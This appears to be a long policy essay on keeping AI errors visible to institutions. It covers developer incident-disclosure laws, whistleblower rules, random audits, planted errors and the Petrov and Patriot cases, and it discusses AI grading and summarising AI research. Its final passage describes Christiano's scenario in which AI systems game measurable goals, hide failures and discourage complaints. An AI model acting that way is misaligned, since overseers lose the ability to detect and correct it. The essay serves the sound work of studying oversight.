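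The penalties may also have little effect. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The EU's limit is at least 15 times higher as a share of revenue.

All these reporting duties apply only after the developer recognises an incident and decides that it qualifies. Illinois's audit law addresses that weakness, because an auditor may find something the developer overlooked or classified as research. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor can access. For example, an auditor who had read only OpenAI's security files in July would have missed the wiki posts.

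Australia had no comparable duty. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the government started a rapid review of notification rules for AI companies, and it now has more reason to introduce the AI safety legislation it is considering for 2027. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would support mandatory breach reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was checking its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, so the list of incidents may be incomplete.

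### People who could speak up

Employees often know about a fault long before a regulator does. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the developer's response.

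SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and an engineer on another team who happens to notice a suspicious log. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in other roles who report illegal conduct, but a developer that keeps quiet about a fault may not have broken any law. The EU extends its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act, and its AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel.

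Staff have had reasons to be careful about disclosing faults. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public. Its new incident procedure goes further than the law requires by letting any employee raise a case, but its own safety and alignment teams decide what happens next.

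AI companies could also have outside evaluators work inside them permanently. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Someone who works there every week could see an incident before anyone has tidied up the evidence, and would not need a new invitation each time. Judging by the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators would need to choose their own questions, query unreleased models, and publish over the company's objection, at least on anything that isn't a real security secret. If the company could remove them for an unwelcome finding, they would face the same problem as the investigators who worried about their next invitation.

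### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that failure. Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, warns the authorities about urgent hazards and publishes a searchable database. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, pays for the system and generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.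 The system has received more than two million reports.

An equivalent for AI would let an engineer at one developer warn engineers at the others, and a hospital warn other hospitals, without waiting for lawyers. It would also cover the small faults that the incident laws leave out. But the comparison has limits. There are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing the name from a report about a new model may not hide where it came from. Pilots also have a personal stake in the safety of the aircraft they fly. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA's database can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

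### When waiting is reasonable

Developers have good reasons not to publish immediately. Early accounts are often wrong, and the Medicare email was wrong about credentials. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators revised their report substantially after each new batch of data, and a version published after the first two days would have been worse. The Medicare portal stayed online and vulnerable until 15 September, so a blog post in August could have attracted attackers.

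Victims of a breach may also want to keep it quiet. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". An agency might ask for this because it needs time to fix the vulnerability, because it wants to avoid embarrassment, or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

These are good reasons to delay publication, but they hardly apply to a private warning. Attackers learn nothing from a phone call to the agency's security team, and the agency could have closed the portal a month earlier even if OpenAI did not yet know everything the model had taken. Kwon conceded this at the hearing, saying OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A sensible rule would allow a day or two to warn whoever is affected, perhaps two weeks to notify a regulator, and longer to publish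 an account. It would also require the developer to correct the first notice if it turns out to be wrong.

On the evidence so far, developers eventually disclose serious faults, including some that nobody else had noticed, but not reliably in time. Whether they disclose everything is much harder to judge, because hidden incidents don't appear in any table.

### Checking disclosures against independent finds

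Incidents that outsiders discover on their own can help estimate how many incidents a developer has not disclosed. Suppose that researchers, website owners and affected agencies find 20 incidents involving one developer's models, and that the developer had already disclosed 12 of them. That suggests it discloses about 60 per cent of incidents, though with only 20 cases the true share could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. If the developer has disclosed 30 incidents, the estimated total would be around 50, of which the developer and outsiders together have revealed 38.

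Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. It works only if being in one catch doesn't affect a fish's chance of being in the other. AI incidents don't meet that condition very well. Outsiders tend to find conspicuous incidents on public websites, and a developer may also be more likely to disclose these because it expects others to find them. If so, the method would make the developer look more open than it is. Outsiders also won't come across a fault that stays inside a company's own computers.

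The present record is far too small for the calculation. The wiki posts count against OpenAI, since outsiders found them and the company had kept quiet. The Medicare breach counts in its favour on detection, because the agency had not noticed it. A useful test would need several years of incidents from several developers, with the dates when someone first noticed each incident, when the company classified it, and when it told those affected. Regulators would need to inspect the internal incident logs, including entries marked as research, because the wiki posts would have been filed as research.

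## Can errors be kept visible at an acceptable cost?

An institution that cannot count on developers to report faults in time has to find some of them itself. Deference makes this harder because it removes corrective signals. Managers can restore some of these signals, but every method takes staff time, and some may make current decisions slightly worse in exchange for earlier warning of a fault.

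### Random audits of accepted cases

The most direct method is to draw cases at random from those staff accepted and have experts establish ground truth in each one. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of those cases, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the error rate is 2 per cent, auditors who recognise every error have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 150 cases. If they recognise only 60 per cent of errors, they need about 250 cases for the same chance.

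Detecting a rise in the error rate is harder than finding a single error. Suppose an agency's auditors catch every error in 150 cases a month, and the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. They would find an average of three errors a month before the change and six after it. If the agency investigates whenever they find six or more, it will have a false alarm in about 8 per cent of months before the change, or roughly once a year. After the change, it will miss the doubling in 44 per cent of months, but the chance of missing it three months in a row is only about 9 per cent.

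Auditing only the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the AI can mislead managers, who may prefer this approach because those cases look most likely to contain errors. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists gave a different answer from the AI in roughly 370 readings, and the AI was wrong in 27 of these, or 7 per cent. Across all readings it was wrong in 2.3 per cent. An auditor who examined only the disputed readings would have overestimated the AI's error rate threefold and missed the 93 of its 120 errors that the pathologists had accepted.

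Reviewers who choose what to check don't choose a representative sample. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which allowed about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses, concentrating on borderline grades, or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. All three approaches could miss a mistake the AI made with high confidence on a dull test.

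As in the earlier example of ships carrying weapons parts, a random sample will usually miss rare, severe errors unless it is very large. If one case in 10,000 contains such an error, auditors need to sample about 30,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of including one. An agency can improve the odds by auditing dangerous decisions more heavily. For example, it might check one in ten refusals that would leave a family without income, but only one in 500 routine renewals. This works only if the severe errors occur in the kinds of decision the agency chose to audit more heavily.

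If each audit takes an hour, 150 a month will occupy roughly one full-time employee. Auditors should reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, or they may anchor on it, and they need the original evidence as well as the AI's summary. Similarly, national security rules can require airport staff to search a set share of bags by hand. If staff choose the bags at random, including some that the X-ray screener has passed, the searches show what the screener missed.

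### Random exceptions to the AI's advice

An audit cannot recover an outcome that never happened. For example, reviewing a refused loan application cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid. To fill gaps caused by selective labels, the bank has to approve a random selection of the applications it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing 2,000 applicants, and the bank lends to 100 of them by lottery. If 20 default, the bank can estimate a default rate of 20 per cent for all 2,000, with a plausible range of 13 to 29 per cent. The lottery matters because a loan officer would have picked the 100 who looked safest. If each default costs the bank £2,000 and each repaid loan earns £200, the experiment costs £24,000. The bank would break even at a default rate of 9 per cent, so it now has evidence that the AI was right to refuse these applicants as a group.

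An institution can also hide the AI's advice in a random share of cases to see what staff decide without it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included an unaided group in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for unaided people. Without the unaided group, the researchers might have attributed the low score to the difficulty of the questions.

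Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 42 per cent of the time unaided and 56 per cent of the time with AI advice and an explanation. An institution with the same gap that hid the advice in one case in 20 would lose 14 percentage points of accuracy on those cases and 0.7 points overall. The unaided cases would also give staff practice and show whether their skill was declining.

Withholding advice selectively has a different purpose, which is to prevent errors. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. They then adjusted the model to give it fewer opportunities to mislead. This may work, but it doesn't provide a fair comparison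 between aided and unaided decisions, because the cases without advice differ from the rest.

Random exceptions are easiest to defend when either decision would be reasonable, or when the exception can only benefit the person concerned. An agency might approve a few doubtful claims by lottery, but it should not refuse sound ones to see what happens. A judge could not lawfully release a dangerous defendant to get better data, and where the stakes are too high to experiment, the gap in the record remains. But courts that assign cases almost at random already leave it to chance whether a defendant faces a strict or a lenient judge, and researchers have learned a great deal from this.

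### Recording a person's judgement first

If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, the institution keeps a record of disagreement even when they later defer. The record also shows whether the AI corrected a mistake or introduced one.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other gave an initial answer using ordinary references, then saw the analysis and could revise.

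| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between physicians who saw the AI first and those who answered first could easily be chance. But those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

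The trial is therefore evidence against answering first if the only aim is the best score today. It is much weaker evidence about which order catches more AI errors, because the AI did better than the unaided physicians, so anything that moved them closer to its answer tended to raise their scores. Only the physicians who answered first left a record of what the AI changed. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that showed everyone the AI's answer first could not have identified those 12 cases.

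The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the prompt contained both the case and the answer. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when they were in the prompt, compared with 3 per cent when they weren't. A physician might take such agreement as confirmation. The remedy is to run the AI separately and store its answer before it receives the physician's.

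Answering first is one of several *cognitive forcing* designs, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. Buçinca and colleagues tested it alongside a 30-second wait for the AI's suggestion and a button people had to press to see it. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw a suggestion and explanation immediately. This was a large improvement, but people with no AI still did much better, at 49 per cent. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

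People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking seemed to gain more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, though those who didn't enjoy it also improved at finding the right ingredient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. A caseworker who resents the extra step could type "approve" every time to reach the AI's answer, and the record would then appear to show independent judgements that were never made. Asking for a first answer in only a random tenth of cases would reduce the burden, but it would not remove the temptation to do this.

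### Errors planted on purpose

Airports have used planted errors for many years. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure how well screeners detect them from real cases alone, and people are also more likely to miss things they seldom see.

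Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Because the images vary in difficulty, a screener's score depends partly on luck. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

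*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Screeners' scores on about 100 planted images had a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The airport planted an image in 2.9 per cent of bags, so a screener would see 100 in about 3,450 bags. Reliability of 0.9, which experts recommend when a score has consequences for someone's job, would take roughly 390 images and 13,300 bags. The scores also predicted which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests. An earlier study found a modest link in one data set and none in another.

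Planted images can also show how attention changes during a shift. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which detection at security checkpoints fell after ten minutes when workload was high, and then declined faster. An agency could use the same method to measure how long its staff can review AI reports before they start missing errors.

Suppose the agency alters 2 per cent of its AI reports, for instance by deleting a payment from a summary of bank records. A caseworker with 30 cases a day would take about eight months to see 100 altered reports, but an office of 50 caseworkers would see them in less than four days. The agency could therefore measure the office's catch rate quickly, though not each caseworker's.

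In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, staff checked 1,000 claims and found 15 errors, but managers did not know the catch rate. If the same staff caught 30 per cent of planted errors, managers could divide 15 by 0.3 and estimate that the checked claims contained 50 errors, which is the true number.

The calculation works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. In one study, screeners said that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. If caseworkers learn to recognise planted errors, they will catch most of them, and managers will underestimate how many real errors remain. The agency must also restore every altered report before anyone makes a final decision, even if the caseworker misses the change.

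### Alerts without recommendations

An AI can flag a case that needs care without showing the person its recommendation. The person then has to form a judgement, which the institution can compare with the AI's recommendation.

In an article for the business school INSEAD, which Wharton republished, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important. Players also had games with no help.

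Showing players the best move improved that move the most, but they then took longer over their next moves and made more mistakes. Alerts improved the immediate move less but led to better play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. An alert gave expert players more than 70 per cent of the benefit of being shown the move, but weaker players gained less from alerts and often needed explicit advice.

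The researchers think that ready-made answers interrupt a player's thinking and reduce effort. Another possible explanation is that the recommended moves are too hard for the player to follow up. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is best only if equally good play follows, which a person may be unable to provide. A strong engine may lead a club player into a position that only another engine could handle. If the problem is reduced effort, alerts should help, but if it is difficulty, the AI could recommend a simpler move that the player can follow up.

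Chess suits alerts unusually well because an engine can identify critical moments very accurately. A benefits system might fail to flag the very claims it has assessed wrongly, and an alert could then make matters worse by drawing attention to other claims. Alerts also take time to act on, so a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction instead. Poulidis and colleagues accept that explicit advice is better in such cases.

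### Labels that travel with a report

The officials who planned to board the Chinese ship seem to have learned only at the last moment that a chatbot had identified its cargo. A label on the identification could have shown which system made it, which documents the system used, and whether anyone had checked the answer against the manifest. Writing such a label takes little time if the software fills in most of it.

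Labels help most when reports appear to support each other. A commander who saw that two reports relied on the same chatbot answer would know to count them once. Labels also help after someone finds an error. If the military learned that a chatbot misread a certain kind of manifest, it could search for every report that depended on the chatbot and warn the recipients. Without labels, officials would have to rely on analysts to remember which reports they had written with AI.

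There is little evidence on whether labels make readers more careful. The display in Everett and colleagues' trial marked each diagnosis as coming from the physician, the AI or both, and listed evidence for and against it. But the researchers didn't compare this display with an unmarked one, and the AI failed to produce the display in about 10 per cent of cases in the group that answered first. A hiring experiment with 93 people, also described by Spichak, gives some guidance on what to show readers. Participants chose suitable candidates more often when they knew about the system's error rates and biases, and when they saw several ratings instead of one overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not help.

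More explanation can also make readers too trusting. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which AI-written explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. A label should therefore link to the original evidence, not only to the AI's account of it. Readers may also stop noticing labels once nearly every document has one, and a label is easily lost when someone copies a paragraph into a new report. An agency could measure how often labels are lost by following 100 labelled findings through its offices and counting how many still had their labels when they reached a decision-maker.

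### Appeals, and people who never appeal

People affected by a decision often know facts that the institution lacks, and they check their own cases for free. To use this information, the institution must link each appeal or complaint to the AI output behind the decision and look for patterns. In the oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues, for example, a hospital compliance officer uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained. Collecting complaints is not enough if staff treat each one as an isolated problem, as Horizon's helpline shows.

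Appeals can mislead an agency about who its errors harm most. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 50 people in a prosperous town and 100 in a poor one. If 40 per cent of those in the prosperous town appeal successfully and 5 per cent in the poor one, the agency will record 20 errors in the prosperous town and only 5 in the poor one, even though the poor town had twice as many. Some errors are also invisible to the people they harm. For example, asylum seekers who never see the summary of their interview can't report what it left out.

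The agency can correct for this by reviewing the cases of a random sample of people who did not appeal. It should contact them as well as reread their files, because a missing document won't appear in the file. It also needs to audit approvals, since few people complain about a payment they should not have received. Appeals are a poor source of early warning because they may take months to decide.

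### What each arrangement can reveal

| Arrangement | Errors it is best at revealing | Errors it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Common errors that staff accepted | Rare severe errors; outcomes that never occurred | Expert time |
| Random exceptions | Wrong refusals or detentions whose outcomes nobody would otherwise see | Errors in cases too dangerous to experiment on | Worse decisions in some cases |
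| Judgement recorded first | Errors that a person notices unaided | Errors that people and the AI share | Time on each case |
| Planted errors | Lapses in reviewers' attention | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant | Preparing and safely removing them |
| Alerts without recommendations | Mistakes in cases the AI finds important | Mistakes in cases it fails to flag | Time, and less help for novices |
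| Origin labels | Unsupported claims and repeated sources | Errors in the original evidence | Upkeep as reports are copied |
| Appeals and complaints | Harm that the affected person can recognise | Harm to people who don't appeal; errors in their favour | Delay, and effort by those affected |

Random audits and planted errors work particularly well together, because audits estimate how often the AI is wrong and planted errors estimate how many mistakes staff catch. Random exceptions have greater drawbacks and are worthwhile mainly where a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome.

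### Whether the checks are worth their cost

People who favour deference object that many of these arrangements make decisions slower and worse. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists in which an AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, so encouraging them to rely more on their own judgement could have lowered their accuracy further. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a summary of a medical journal article, also warns that physician supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy.

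The meal experiment suggests how a method that helps with a poor AI may do harm with a good one. Forced thinking improved accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed, which implies a loss of about five points when the AI was right. If both figures held for an AI that was wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, forced thinking would reduce overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. The five-point loss is a rough inference from averages and could be due to chance.

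One option is for an institution to collect disagreements with the AI without acting on each of them. A caseworker can record her own judgement while the agency follows the AI, and auditors can study a decision after it has taken effect. This leaves accuracy unchanged and requires only time. Staff might lose interest in judgements that change nothing, so the agency would need to compare some of them with ground truth and tell staff how accurate they were.

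The time spent on audits should also be weighed against the value of noticing a change in the error rate. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month with an AI that is wrong in 5 per cent of them, and once in ten years the error rate jumps to 25 per cent, adding 2,000 wrong decisions a month. If audits reveal the jump six months earlier than complaints would, and the agency can then restore the old system at once, the audits prevent 12,000 wrong decisions. At 150 hours a month, ten years of audits take 18,000 hours, or an hour and a half for each wrong decision prevented. If the jump happened once in a century, audits would take 15 hours for each one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a wrong decision does, since a wrongful refusal of asylum justifies far more checking than a misdirected letter.

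Supporters and critics of these checks could therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how often AI systems deteriorate and how long the damage would go unnoticed without the checks.

### The missing field evidence

Only the baggage studies follow large numbers of staff through years of ordinary work, but they measure how well staff find objects in X-ray images, not mistakes in an AI's report. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an hour on written cases, and the meal experiment took about 15 minutes. Neither study could show whether people still record honest first judgements after six months, when the task has become routine.

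The most useful missing measurement is the time between the start of a fault and the moment someone able to fix it finds out. Researchers could randomly assign benefits offices to different arrangements, keep the AI the same, and compare detection times, corrected decisions and staff hours over a year or more. They would need to count people who never appealed as well as those who did. Serious deterioration may be too rare to occur during the trial, so they could introduce a harmless fault in every office, such as an outdated phone number in letters, and time how long each office takes to trace it to the AI. Staff might respond faster to a fault that cost claimants money, but introducing one would be much harder to justify.

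## Would errors be caught before a catastrophe?

Audits, appeals and planted errors work against mistakes that recur. An agency whose AI wrongly refuses benefit claims can find some of the errors, fix the system and pay the people it owes. The harm may be serious, but the agency learns from early cases in time to prevent later ones. With a catastrophe, that feedback comes too late. The decision that causes it may be too rare for anyone to have a record of the system's accuracy, too fast for anyone to check, or impossible to undo.

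A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A warning system with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without one, while a system ten times safer has a 98 per cent chance. Because 20 years without a disaster hardly distinguish the two systems, an institution can learn more from near misses, if someone records them.

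An ordinary error can also become a catastrophe when many institutions make it at once. Suppose 100 agencies each use a different AI system, and each system has a 5 per cent chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. About five agencies will have a faulty system each year, and the other 95 can take over urgent work. If all 100 share one system, the yearly average is still five, but on average all the agencies fail together in one year out of 20 and none fail in the other 19.

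### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls a siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Four more launches appeared, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

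The nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig (1994) explains that Soviet warnings were supposed to come from two kinds of detector that worked on different physical principles, satellites and ground radars. The Soviet Union could not follow this rule strictly because it never finished its radar network. The radars could also detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, so a lack of radar detections in the first minutes after a satellite warning would have been weak evidence that the warning was false.

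Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault. They could also look at the satellite picture, which did not confirm a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists Petrov's other reasons for doubt: a surprise attack was unlikely, the United States would not start a war with only a few missiles, and the system was new and known to give false alarms. If, hypothetically, such a false alarm happened once in ten years and a surprise attack with five missiles once in 10,000 years, an alarm like this one would be false about 999 times in 1,000.

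Petrov reported a malfunction, though he thought there was only a 50-50 chance that the alert was false and had to wait 23 minutes to be sure. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov told the BBC that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which made him suspicious. Those levels probably all processed the same satellite's signal, in which case they could not have revealed that the light came from the sun.

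The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because at least three command centres above his would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. The alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically anyway. At most, the leadership might have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. Podvig therefore considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although he admits that the surviving record is fragmentary.

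The safeguard Podvig describes depended on many people judging separately and knowing that the equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 missile command centres, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. If every centre had relied on the same AI system's assessment, they might all have obeyed. A more dependable warning system would also have given Petrov less reason to doubt it.

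The false alarm did lead to a correction. A commission investigated, and the following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to keep the American missile fields always in view from a second angle. Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles had less time than Petrov, and their training discouraged doubt. On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

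The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the Patriot crew could check in the minute or so they had. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted identification code but had not loaded a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

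US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules and the training among the causes. It also criticised the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

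On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the computer had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the invasion, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights. Two shootdowns amount to one in roughly 20,000 flights, yet they made up 18 per cent of American engagements. The board found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, that batteries were badly connected to other air-defence systems, and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. That procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of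 friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths, so making crews slower to fire would risk letting missiles through.

Hawley's explanation, automation bias, is doubtful by the usual definition, at least for the Tornado, because the crew had hardly any contrary evidence in front of them. They lacked knowledge of the system's faults. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached the crews' training. Exercises had also shown that the identification system was poor. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which concluded that some officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of focusing on ballistic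 missiles. So the warnings came before anyone died, but the Army did not act on them adequately.

### Policy on AI in nuclear decisions

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a nonbinding resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Its central demand, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks.

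In committee, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against it, and 44 abstained. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

A government can vote against the resolution and still oppose letting machines launch missiles. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrower because it leaves open how much of the warning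 an AI may prepare.

Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. A 2024 revision extended this to other massive air and space attacks. Podvig doubts that Russia has abandoned the Soviet practice of waiting, but if it has, an error in the warning system would be far more dangerous than in 1983.

Requiring human control would not have saved the Tornado, because people decided to fire the missile. A stronger policy would also require a second source with a different kind of evidence, time to consult it, and operators who know how the system has failed before.

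### When AI reports on AI research

A laboratory that delegates research to AI can lose independent evidence more slowly. An agent designs an experiment, runs it and writes up the result. A second model grades the work, and a third condenses many such reports for the managers who decide whether to train a larger model or release the current one. Some claims are easy to test, such as whether a program runs. Claims that a safety method will work on a more capable model, or that a set of tests has not missed a danger, are much harder to check. If the models share a blind spot, all three could miss the same error, and managers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. For this reason, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, would defer only to AIs that have good judgement where feedback is poor.

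In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

If Claude truly leads a share *p* of the work, the measured share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*,

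where *a* is the chance that the rater recognises work Claude led, and *b* is the chance that it wrongly counts other work. With *a* at 90 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, a true share of 20 per cent would produce a reading of 26. The February reading limits how far such mistakes can explain the rise. If the same rater used the same rules, it wrongly counted less than about 1 per cent of the work that month. But *b* may have grown since, because more tasks now come close to being led by Claude and are harder to classify. People could check by rating 400 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the model's ratings, which would give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

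Even a perfect rating would show only who led the work. An AI can lead research that reaches the wrong conclusion, so someone still has to review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company. Suppose a piece of code takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, of which review takes 71 per cent. Handing review to an AI could then save up to two hours, while speeding up the writing further could save at most 48 minutes. People are evidently still checking the code, but the company has a strong reason to have them check less.

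### How institutions could lose touch gradually

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a society could fail without any single disastrous decision. Machine learning is good at achieving goals people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but people actually want fewer crimes, which is harder to measure. At first both numbers fall together, and when they don't, somebody notices and improves the measure. But as AI systems get better at improving the measured results, they find subtler ways to do so, including hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Eventually people can't detect these methods quickly enough to correct them.

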